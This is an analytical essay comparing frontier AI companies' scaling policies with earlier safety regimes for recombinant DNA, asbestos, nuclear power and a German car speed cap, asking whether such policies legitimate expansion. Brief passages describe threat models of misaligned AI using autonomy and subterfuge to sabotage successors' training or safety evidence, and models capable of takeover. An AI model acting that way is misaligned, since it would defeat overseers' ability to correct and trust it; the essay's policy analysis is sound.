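# Frontier AI scaling policies compared with past safety regimes for hazardous technologies

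## What scaling policies are, and the charge against them

A scaling policy is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI sets out which model abilities would require which protective measures. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and several other companies now have similar policies. "Scaling" means making AI systems more capable than any before them, and "frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. The policies mostly deal with catastrophes that such models might cause or help to cause, for example by guiding someone through making a biological weapon.

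AI companies wrote their own scaling policies and have kept building more capable models under them. Some critics say the main effect of such a regime is to make the continued expansion of a hazardous technology acceptable. This legitimation charge could also be made against earlier safety regimes: the guidelines for recombinant DNA research that followed the 1975 Asilomar conference, the doctrine that people could keep using asbestos under controls, and the regulation of nuclear power by levels of acceptable risk.

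### The if-then structure

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit, then called ARC Evals, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked developers to state what level of capability they could handle safely with their present protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling until those protections improved. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of the policies, summarized this as "if-then commitments". His wording, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), is that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place.

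METR's own example was biological weapons. The *if* is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Here it might be a language model's ability to guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. To find out whether a model has reached the threshold, the developer runs evaluations, which test what the model can do when someone tries hard to draw out its abilities. The *then* is a pair of safeguards. Nobody, inside or outside the company, should be able to get the model's help with weapons. The company's security should also be good enough to stop anyone stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief could use them to run the model without the company's restrictions. A developer that can't prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even internally. If it can't prevent theft, it must secure the weights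 as well as it can and stop developing further models with that ability until its security is good enough.

That last step is a pause trigger, a condition stated in advance under which development or release must stop. In METR's design, it gives companies a reason to follow the rest of the policy, because a company that wants to keep scaling must first get its protections working. METR did allow a developer to continue if it thought rivals' scaling was unacceptably risky and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, provided that it told its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

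Real policies vary this pattern. OpenAI's has two levels for each kind of risk, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems with no human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule this out for Astra, an unreleased model. That doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI tightened its security controls, extended its monitoring, and paused internal work with Astra that fell short of the new standard. After more tests, it confirmed the rating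 on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical.

Anthropic has moved further from the original design. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) centers on a table that gives two responses to each condition. One column lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the other lists what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. For instance, if a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises to keep up its existing filters, access controls and security. The industry standard is higher and requires a strong argument that neither users nor people who steal the model would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard in this case, but it states that it "cannot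 commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

### Which companies have one

Only Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies date from 2023. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that December, after Anthropic's policy. The version history on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page begins in May 2024. That month, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025 METR had found twelve policies, none from a Chinese developer. They were published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

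Not every policy has the whole if-then structure. All twelve companies described safeguards for deployment, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. METR counted Anthropic's version 2.2, which the company has since replaced. The documents change often. Anthropic's ninth version, numbered 3.4, took effect in July 2026, and Google DeepMind reached version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company's framework would change again.

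### The charge

In its strongest form, the charge is that a scaling policy could do harm even if the company follows it sincerely and to the letter. The argument runs roughly as follows. The developers admit that their technology could be catastrophic, which would ordinarily put them under pressure to stop, or to prove their systems safe before building them. A scaling policy relieves that pressure by replacing the question of whether anyone should build these systems with the narrower question of whether a particular model has crossed a particular line. The company draws the line, runs the test and interprets the result. Usually it finds that the model hasn't crossed the line, and development continues with the model deemed safe. If a model seems likely to cross the line, the company can redraw it. Meanwhile, legislators who might have stepped in see an industry that appears to be regulating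 itself.

In *Taking control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argued that policies built on testing for dangerous capabilities put the burden of proof on the wrong side, since they let scaling go ahead until risks have already appeared. They wanted governments to prohibit development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer could first show that its system was safe.

Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of new technologies, objected to AI companies judging their own risks. His *Figuring on Biggering* responds to a British government proposal for "responsible capability scaling", published just before the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. He argued that governments can't trust companies to scale responsibly by themselves, and shouldn't adopt the companies' framing of the problem in policy. He drew on Rachel Coldicutt of the consultancy Careful Industries, who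 had pointed out that the people building AI are not the best placed to assess its risks. Coldicutt supports the charge at most partly, since by Stilgoe's account she thought the proposal a good start.

In October 2023, a reader replying to a defence of the policies predicted that the public would take "responsible scaling policy" to mean "It's maximally safe to keep pushing ahead with AI". *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, a critique from the same debate, praised the attempt to commit to specific practices but predicted that the framework would do harm by default, and proposed building on standard risk management instead.

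In 2023 this charge was a forecast. There is now some evidence for it, much of it gathered by the Future of Life Institute, which published that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest AI training runs. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks with "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Its reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute has a side in this argument, but its findings support the part of the charge about redrawing lines. They are much weaker evidence of legitimation, because a policy can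 be weak without having reassured anybody. Showing legitimation would require evidence that legislators, customers or the public held back because the policies existed.

### The defence

Most of the best-known defenders of scaling policies helped create them. METR credits Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content of the RSP idea. Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic and helped draft its first policy. Karnofsky set out his views in *We're Not Ready* (2023), where he disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. These ties are a reason to read the defenders carefully, but their arguments are better than critics sometimes suggest.

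They never claimed that voluntary policies would be enough. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano wrote that a competent state would regulate at once, and that a durable, global and well-enforced pause would reduce risk more than even very good RSPs. But he thought such a pause was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger, and argued that the policies would help in the meantime. He expected them to create urgency around protections that a company would otherwise put off. Because the policies are public, outsiders could also see what a company considers adequate and dispute it. He thought they would make regulation easier too, partly by giving regulators existing practice to work from and partly because they "legitimize the idea that serious precautions can be necessary". Christiano therefore also expected the policies to confer legitimacy,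 but on precautions.

Christiano also suggested that very good RSPs, well implemented, might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold. A commenter found this wild, since the likely result was a pause of a few years at most. Christiano replied that he had been imagining international coordination to regulate AI development, so his figure is not an estimate of what the voluntary policies achieve. He also conceded that if a tenfold cut still left private companies running a 1% risk of human extinction, people could reasonably object to calling that "responsible", and that it would be bad if the word gave a false sense of security.

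In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Hubinger told campaigners for a pause that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have in mind some condition for ending it, and suggested writing that condition into an RSP. He hoped companies would first promise to stop scaling at certain capabilities and resume only when they met certain safety targets, and that governments would then turn these promises into law. He thought evaluators could, with careful work, reliably measure what a model is able to do, but not yet what it would choose to do. He therefore argued that an RSP should explicitly leave the safety test blank for models that might be capable of taking over, and that scaling should stop there unless researchers learn how to fill in the blank.

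This is a real answer to Miotti and Wasil, because Hubinger's design does put the burden of proof on the developer at the level where it matters most. But the design may not survive in practice. Hubinger thought companies would sign up readily because the strictest conditions applied only to future models, and people give up future value more easily than present value. However, companies can also easily withdraw a promise before it starts to constrain them, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In early 2025, one commenter on Hubinger's essay thought its title was wrong for voluntary policies and roughly right for RSPs imposed through international regulation. Hubinger replied that government had always been the second step of his plan.

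Both sides agree that voluntary policies are insufficient, but they disagree about whether the policies help or hinder adequate regulation. Christiano said his support depended on this, and that he would have "significant reservations" if he thought RSPs made regulation harder. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws that draw on the companies' frameworks, so the claim that the policies simply prevent regulation already looks wrong. But the policies could still hinder adequate regulation by leading to laws that adopt the companies' own terms.

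### The earlier regimes

Critics who spell out the historical comparison are hard to find, and those who do tend to treat the older regime as the better one. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argued that AI developers invoke the nuclear age while discarding the stricter risk thresholds that came out of it. Miotti and Wasil likewise treated nuclear safety as a model to copy. Asbestos comes up mostly in passing. Stilgoe mentioned the century that passed between the first warnings and a ban, and *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* reports that the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has compared AI to asbestos, meaning the technology itself and not the safety frameworks around it. Otherwise, the comparison appears largely in forum comments and satire. The full historical version of the charge is therefore partly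 a reconstruction, and it concerns the following regimes.

In the early 1970s, researchers developed a technique for splicing together DNA from different organisms, and the product is called recombinant DNA. Leading biologists called for a halt to some of these experiments in 1974, and scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss how to resume. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 that permitted most experiments, with stricter containment for those with a higher estimated hazard, and prohibited a few kinds.

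Asbestos is a fibrous mineral whose dust causes lung scarring and cancer. Manufacturers put it into insulation, cement and brake linings for much of the twentieth century. From the 1970s onward, the industry and the Canadian government promoted the doctrine of controlled use, which held that mining, manufacture and sale could continue if exposure stayed below a limit. Canada banned asbestos in 2018.

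Civil nuclear power dates from the 1950s. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation in 1975, licensed companies to build and run reactors when it judged that the public was adequately protected. In 1986 it adopted quantitative safety goals, which state in numbers the highest yearly risk of death or accident that a regulator treats as acceptable.

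## What the comparison has to show

All three regimes let a hazardous technology continue, but so does almost any safety rule short of a ban, including the rules that work. The charge therefore has to involve more than that. It mixes three claims: that expansion continued under the regime, that the regime helped cause the expansion, and that the expansion was a mistake.

The charge that scaling policies legitimated AI development depends on showing that they affected it. If AI companies would have built the same models at the same speed without the policies, then the policies legitimated nothing, however weak they are and however badly things turn out. This step is easy to skip in the case of asbestos, because hardly anyone now defends its spread and it feels natural to blame whatever rules were in force at the time.

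Causing an expansion isn't always a fault, either. Han and Lenaerts (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modeled a short race for supremacy in AI. They found that voluntary commitments led to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario they considered, whereas regulating a poorly understood technology could stifle it. In their model, though, peers or an institution sanctioned developers who broke a commitment, while the scaling policies of 2023 included no such penalty.

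### The counterfactual test

Anyone who says that a regime caused an expansion is also saying what would have happened without it. Without scaling policies, at least two outcomes were possible. The companies might have built the same models anyway, perhaps with worse protections, or legislators might have seen that nobody was managing the danger and imposed something stricter. The charge that the policies caused an expansion requires the second outcome to have been realistic. Christiano's doubts about a pause put him closer to expecting the first.

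American courts faced a question of this kind when people living near two nuclear plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas challenged the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act limited what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident, and by the 1970s the limit was $560 million. To get a hearing, the residents had to show that the plants depended on the Act. The trial court found a "substantial likelihood" that Duke could not finish and run the plants "but for" the Act, and the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that finding in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978). Much of the evidence came from congressional hearings in 1956 and 1957, where utilities and equipment makers had flatly refused to take part in nuclear power without a cap on their liability.

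If private companies had stayed away, the government might have built the reactors itself. Chief Justice Burger wrote that, whether or not this speculation was accurate, private companies were in fact operating the plants. That was enough to decide who could sue, but it doesn't show whether the Act expanded nuclear power, because the government might have built the reactors without it. The testimony is also open to doubt, since companies that wanted a liability cap had a strong incentive to say they wouldn't build without one.

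Even so, this is better evidence than exists for most safety regimes, and Price-Anderson was an easier case. It relieved companies of a large financial risk, and Congress openly intended it to encourage the industry. A voluntary scaling policy relieves nobody of legal liability, so its effect on expansion has to come mainly through what other people believe.

Some evidence suggests that beliefs can work this way. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) found that fairly modest voluntary environmental programs by companies made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek tough government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined, and the 2017 working paper reported it only when nearly all did. A theoretical model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* points the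 same way, because the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay.

These results make the charge plausible for AI but do not establish it, because the experiments concerned the environment and measured support for regulation rather than the laws governments pass. For AI, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, found that respondents on average preferred government authority to private authority. Brazilians leaned slightly toward self-regulation by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. The experiment did not test how company frameworks affect these views, but it suggests that most people still wanted government rules after three years of scaling policies.

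*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) describes how American growers sprayed their apples with arsenic in the 1920s. Federal officials spent a decade trying to educate the growers, with little success. Then a British family fell ill from imported apples, and the British government threatened to embargo American produce. The shippers' association took steps to limit arsenic on export fruit. Fruit for Americans improved more gradually, and residues in the United States stayed above the level Britain allowed, which Morone and Woodhouse attribute to the farm lobby in Congress. Because the same industry sold into both markets, comparing them shows roughly what the embargo threat added.

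AI offers few contrasts like this because, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, the companies' safety policies apply identically in every jurisdiction. The closest is China, where companies built powerful models but, by METR's count, published no scaling policies. This is evidence against the idea that expansion needs a policy to justify it, but weak evidence, because those companies face a different government and public.

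### How historical comparisons mislead

Some industries promised safety and then did great harm, but a comparison limited to them can't show that the promises explain the harm, because industries that turned out well may have made similar promises. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) tries to avoid this problem. It draws lessons from the way tobacco and oil companies misrepresented evidence, but also from pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts, where it argues that rules served both innovation and public trust. It gives the successes less space, but says explicitly that it isn't predicting the same path for AI.

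Another mistake is to match cases on their most striking features. Discussing comparisons between Ukraine and the Munich crisis of 1938, The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* observes that drawing an analogy means deciding that the differences are unimportant. One such difference is that Nazi Germany had no nuclear weapons, and few people would openly defend treating that as unimportant.

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May of Harvard set out a method for examining analogies before acting on them, which Donato (2024) summarizes in *A Framework for Foresight*. Officials first list what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. For any analogy someone offers, they list the similarities and differences, and May advised further discussion unless they could find at least three of each. They also ask "Alexander's question": what new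 evidence would change a presumption? Neustadt and May's model was the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy and his advisers took seriously the similarity between a surprise air strike on Cuba and Pearl Harbor, and dropped less useful parallels with Suez and Berlin.

Scaling policies and the controlled use of asbestos have a fairly even number of similarities and differences. In both cases, the industry promoted the rules, the rules let business continue below a stated limit, and the danger extended to people who had no say in setting it. But asbestos was already known to be killing people, whereas scaling policies mostly concern catastrophes that haven't happened. Asbestos caused harm through repeated exposure, while an AI catastrophe might be a single event. The Canadian government supported controlled use, while AI companies wrote the first scaling policies on their own.

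The other set of lists gives the more useful result. The policies exist and the companies kept scaling, but it is unclear how far legislators relied on the policies. The charge depends on the presumption that legislators would have acted sooner or more strictly without them. Evidence could change this presumption, such as records of a government delaying a bill because the companies had these policies, or of one using the policies to get a bill passed.

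Research on AI governance has mostly compared AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make this comparison. They usually justify it by the technologies' transformative potential, dual use, scientific origins and strategic importance. The differences they list include AI being software, the speed of its progress, the leading role of private companies and the lack of agreement about its risks. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful despite these differences, because it is instructive to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That seems right. But most of the listed similarities are between the technologies rather than their rules, which are the subject of the legitimation charge. Two equally dangerous technologies can have very different rules, and comparing their dangers can't show whether either set of rules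 reassured anyone. Hatz also repeats warnings from this literature that history offers no direct counterfactuals, that a single case is a sample of one, and that the historical record may be biased.

A single past case is a poor basis for a forecast, even when the history is accurate. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, sorts technologies by how well societies have managed them. Societies have done better where the way a technology does harm is already familiar, where operators can build precaution into equipment and routines, or where the risk comes from research itself. They have done worse where the mechanism of harm is new, where the danger depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities. The article counts nuclear power among the successes, as a case of built-in precaution. Recombinant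 DNA experiments look like a risk from research. General-purpose AI seems to belong with the diffuse capabilities, so a good outcome with nuclear power or recombinant DNA would be weak grounds for expecting one with AI. Nor can the asbestos case establish that AI will be managed badly.

### The contrary reading

Morone and Woodhouse began with the common assumption that the United States had botched the regulation of risky technologies. They ended up asking why, despite close calls and dire warnings, these technologies had caused no catastrophe there. They saw four possible explanations. The country might have been lucky. The harm might not have shown up yet. People might have reacted to each danger separately, learning nothing that would help with the next. Or the good record might have come from a deliberate process for finding and reducing risks.

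They explored the last of these through toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect, and found what they called "a surprisingly intelligent process". Regulators protected against the worst outcomes, often erred on the side of caution, tested for hazards in advance, set priorities among risks, and learned from mistakes. They used all five strategies well in few of the cases, and came closest with recombinant DNA. On this reading, a safety regime may be working even if it lets a technology expand.

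The reading has its own selection problem, because it covers only civilian technologies in the United States and only threats that might kill thousands of people a year. That leaves out the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which Morone and Woodhouse call the worst civilian technological disaster in history. They also say asbestos caused a dramatic rise in mesothelioma, a cancer, but don't count it against the record. And their evidence can't easily separate good management from luck, because that also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Still, *Social Control of Technological Risks* supports their case. It draws on four decades of experience and also finds that industrial democracies have had remarkable success with environmental and safety risks.

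If the reading is correct, it counts against the claim that expansion was a mistake, but it does not affect the claim about what caused it. Rules that made reactors safe might also have made them easier to accept, and so helped them spread.

In *The politics of scaling* (2021), Pfotenhauer, Laurent and colleagues argue that business and government increasingly treat growth in scale as an end in itself. They attribute this to three habits of mind: looking for solutions that will scale, treating society as a place for experiments, and valuing projects by their imagined future. Their plainest example is Uber, which lost billions expanding quickly and reached 900 cities in little more than a decade, leaving both the company and the cities unable to deal with the problems that followed.

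Morone and Woodhouse ask how a society survives its risky technologies, while Pfotenhauer and colleagues ask who decided that growth was the goal. A policy for *responsible scaling* does seem to treat that decision as already made, but the Uber example also gives a reason to doubt this criticism. Uber grew very quickly with investors' money while critics accused it of sidestepping safety rules. If the drive to scale is that strong, AI companies may not have needed a safety regime to make their expansion acceptable.

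### The checks

Alexander George, a political scientist, warned that drawing lessons from a single case is dangerous. The method that George and Bennett describe, structured, focused comparison, puts the same questions to every case and confines itself to the aspects that bear on the problem. For this charge, some of the questions should concern who controls the rules, and the rest what happens around them:

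- Who sets the limits?
- How much risk do the limits accept?
- Who measures the risk, and who checks the measurements?
- What makes development stop?
- Who can change the rules, and in which direction do they change them?
- What happens to the rules when they become law?
- Does harm show in time to correct the rules?
- What does a clean safety record prove?
- Who profits from looking safe?

Most of these questions test whether a regime deserves trust, but not whether people trusted it. A strict regime with outside inspectors might reassure the public far more than a weak one, and do more to spread the technology. The questions about law and profit come closest to testing the causal claim, because they concern how other people responded to the rules.

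### A speed limit written by car makers

Long stretches of the German autobahn have no speed limit. In 1987 BMW introduced a sedan electronically limited to 250 km/h. Mercedes, Audi and others adopted the same cap, but Porsche did not. According to Just Auto, the cap defused an effort to legislate a speed limit. European Rubber Journal's *Carmakers are dropping 250kph speed limiters* gives the same account in such similar words that the two are probably not independent. Jalopnik's *Why Did So Many German Performance Cars Cap Their Top Speed* also describes the cap as a response to political pressure, but it attributes that pressure to the Green Party in the 1970s, and the party was not founded until 1980.

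The cap does badly on the checks. The makers set it themselves, at nearly twice the 130 km/h the government recommends on unrestricted stretches, according to DW's *Germany's Autobahn*. In the cap's favor, a limiter is easy to test, but companies did not have to fit one. When BMW and Audi wanted to match faster rivals, they began quietly abandoning the cap. The makers also had much to gain from keeping the roads unrestricted. An Audi executive told Fortune (2021) that the autobahn was a unique selling point for German cars.

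This evidence shows that the cap did little to slow anyone down, and that the makers had a motive for it. It is much less certain that the cap kept the autobahn unrestricted. During the 1970s oil crisis a general limit had lasted only a few months, and the motorists' club ADAC had rallied opposition under the slogan "Free roads for free citizens". Later attempts failed too. With that much opposition, Germany might have gone without a limit whatever BMW did. The cap also did not end the demand for a law. Five years after BMW's move, the Los Angeles Times' *A Brake on Speed Demons* (1992) reported that a speed limit "finally looms".

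Government records from 1987 could settle the matter. If they showed that ministers had the votes for a limit and gave it up because of the cap, the claim about cause would be true. Judging whether giving it up was a mistake would also require weighing the lives and fuel a limit would have saved against the time drivers would have lost. If the records showed that the bill never had a chance of passing, the legitimation charge would fail, even though the car makers wrote the cap for their own benefit and set it at a level almost no driver would notice.

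## Who sets the limits, in asbestos and in AI

Asbestos limits had more credible origins than the car makers' cap, since government inspectors and scientific bodies drew them up from studies of workers' lungs. But the data behind the best-known British limit came from a single company, which had a great deal to lose from a strict one.

### Dust control without a number

In 1930 two British factory inspectors, Merewether and Price, published a study of 363 asbestos workers. About a quarter had asbestosis, lung scarring caused by asbestos dust. The rate was 66% among those who had done the work for 20 years or more and zero among those who had done it for less than four. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that these figures were probably too low, because the inspectors examined only current workers and missed anyone who had left through ill health.

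The pattern suggested that less dust would mean less disease, so Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations in 1931. They dealt with ventilation, medical checks and compensation, but set no maximum dust concentration. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968. The regulations also covered just part of the manufacturing process and left out people who worked with the finished products, whose exposure was often worse. In the 1960s, the American physician Irving Selikoff examined 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years' exposure and found asbestosis in 339.

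In 1938 Waldemar Dreessen and colleagues at the US Public Health Service reported on asbestos textile mills in North Carolina and suggested a tentative limit of 5 million dust particles per cubic foot of air. The mills had dismissed about 150 workers before the study, and few of those who remained had long exposure, so the survey probably missed much of the disease. The instrument also couldn't distinguish asbestos fibres from other dust, so it counted both. Dreessen's group intended the limit to apply only until better data arrived, but it remained the usual American recommendation for decades.

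### Two fibres per millilitre

In 1968 the British Occupational Hygiene Society, a professional body for specialists in workplace hazards, published a limit for chrysotile, or white asbestos, of 2 fibres per millilitre of air, which is two million fibres per cubic metre. Someone doing physical work breathes roughly ten cubic metres of air in a shift, so they could inhale about 20 million fibres a day within the limit.

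The society's committee began by deciding how much disease to accept. It aimed to hold the risk of asbestosis to 1% of people exposed for a working lifetime, and it counted even the earliest detectable signs, such as crackling sounds at the base of the lungs. For data it turned to the Rochdale textile factory of Turner and Newall, Britain's leading asbestos company, and to 290 men who had worked there for at least ten years since 1933. The committee measured exposure in fibre-years, the concentration multiplied by the number of years a man had breathed it. It concluded that 100 fibre-years per millilitre carried a risk of about 1%. Over a working life of 50 years, that gives:

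100 fibre-years per ml ÷ 50 years = 2 fibres per ml

On the same reasoning, a man could breathe 4 fibres per millilitre for 25 years, or 10 for ten years, at the same risk.

The committee's arithmetic was sound, but its data were weak. The factory had measured its dust regularly only since 1951, so the committee had to estimate what the men had breathed before then. The survey covered only men still at work, as the flawed 1930 study had. The limit also took no account of cancer, despite existing evidence from the same factory. In 1953 the company had asked Richard Doll, an independent epidemiologist, to study deaths among its Rochdale workers. He found that those exposed for 20 years or more had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer, and he published the result in 1955 despite the directors' attempts to suppress it.

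The government adopted the 2-fibre limit with its new asbestos regulations in 1969. Ten years later Berry and colleagues, who included company staff, published a further study of 379 men from the Rochdale factory. They estimated that to keep "possible asbestosis" to 1% of men after 40 years, the concentration would have to be somewhere between 0.3 and 1.1 fibres per millilitre. That is a lifetime dose of 12 to 44 fibre-years, compared with the 100 the committee had allowed. The two studies defined early disease slightly differently, but the comparison suggests that the committee's dose was between two and eight times too high by its own standard. Gee and Greenberg report that the epidemiologist Julian Peto had already told a government inquiry that one worker in ten would get asbestosis at the 2-fibre limit, which was ten times the risk the committee had meant to accept.

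The inquiry recommended a limit of 1 fibre per millilitre for white asbestos in 1979, and the government cut the limit to 0.5 in 1984. The society's limit could be corrected because it was tied to a stated risk, which other people could check and find to be wrong. But checking it meant waiting for more of the workers to develop the disease, which takes decades.

### A doctrine for export

Controlled use combined an exposure limit with the industry's claim that white asbestos was safe with proper precautions. Blue asbestos was the type most strongly linked to the cancer mesothelioma. Tweedale and McCulloch trace how companies promoted this view in *Chrysophiles versus Chrysophobes*. By 1972, an association of Quebec mining companies had spent over $2 million on research, much of it on a team at McGill University whose findings the association used to defend white asbestos. In private, the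 association accepted that all three commercial types were "in the same boat". At the British inquiry, the industry argued that production of white and brown asbestos could continue within certain thresholds, and the government accepted that white asbestos rarely caused mesothelioma. In 1976, a working group of the International Agency for Research on Cancer had concluded that all types caused both lung cancer and mesothelioma, and that it could not identify a safe threshold.

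As richer countries tightened their rules, producers looked for buyers elsewhere. In 2002 the world still produced 1.9 million tonnes of asbestos, most of it for Latin America and Asia. Sellers argued that asbestos-cement water pipes would do poor countries more good than harm. That could be true only if safety controls existed in practice. In *A Case Study in Avoiding a Deadly Legacy in Developing Countries*, Lemen and Bingham describe Thailand, where the energy minister said the problems were in the past, but the official responsible for asbestos control said the country lacked the equipment and trained staff. Lemen had surveyed a refugee camp there, where workers and refugees were building housing from asbestos board. They had no protective clothing, didn't know about the danger, and went home with the dust on their clothes.

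France banned asbestos from January 1997, and Canada, then a major exporter, challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization. Canada argued that controlled use was a reasonable alternative that would protect health and restrict trade less. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this argument in March 2001, holding that each country may choose its own level of health protection. France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos disease, and controlled use would have let some of the risk continue. There was also evidence that controls were unreliable in the building trades and among people doing repairs at home. The ruling did not oblige any other country to ban asbestos, but it meant that an exporter could not use the controlled-use argument to make an importing country accept a risk it had decided to refuse.

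Controlled use still has defenders. Nolan and Schachtman's *Submission to the EPA's Request for Additional Information to Protect Americans* (August 2026) urged the US Environmental Protection Agency to treat white asbestos separately from the other types. It is an advocate's document, but part of its case is strong. It cites a risk assessment that estimated blue asbestos to be up to 500 times as potent as white in causing mesothelioma, and it points out that nobody now mines the blue and brown types commercially. The American workplace limit of 0.1 fibres per millilitre is also much stricter than the old British one.

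Their argument about deaths is less convincing. In three groups of American workers exposed to white asbestos, they count 3 mesotheliomas among 2,002 deaths, or 0.15%, against 0.17% for American men in general. But the general figure includes men who had worked with asbestos, so it doesn't show what the rate would be without exposure. Mesothelioma is also only one of the diseases asbestos causes. Hein and colleagues found in 2007 that the largest of the three groups, textile workers in South Carolina, had about twice the expected number of deaths from lung cancer. A limit that seems more than strict enough for mesothelioma may still be too loose for lung cancer, much as the 1968 limit addressed asbestosis but not cancer.

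### The AI thresholds

Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own companies' thresholds, drawing on outside ideas such as METR's. No professional society set the thresholds for them. The staff started mostly from threat models, which are accounts of how a catastrophe might come about, rather than from a record of injuries. They then asked which AI abilities would make each catastrophe possible.

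Anthropic's current table has four rows, covering help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned systems and automated research. A model reaches the threshold for new weapons if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose knowledge is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. It is fairly specific, but it rests on a judgement that expertise is the main barrier. If obtaining materials or getting the laboratory work right is harder, a model could pass the threshold and add little danger.

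The row on misaligned systems concerns AI that might pursue goals its developers did not intend. The threshold applies where people rely heavily on a system that has wide access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomy and subterfuge, so that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. In the near term, Anthropic expects this to matter most inside AI companies, where a system could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. This row is most like an exposure limit, because a company can lower the risk by restricting a system's access without making it less capable.

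A company reaches the automated research threshold if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as double the rate of progress, or two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Fitting two such years into one would mean growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18 times. Doubling researchers' productivity might not achieve this, since twice the input doesn't necessarily give twice the progress.

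The formula is precise, but applying it takes judgement. The company has to compare its progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. The more of its research AI does, the less directly the company can observe that baseline. The threshold also counts both expected and observed acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety, for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. There it judged that the model had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Both statements can be true, since the system card concerns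 a single model and the statement to investors concerns where the company's research is heading, but an outsider would struggle to show that either was false.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 applied its High and Critical levels to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model was generally High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For biological and chemical weapons, a model was High if it gave people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making known threats than the tools available in 2021. It was Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make one from start to finish without human intervention.

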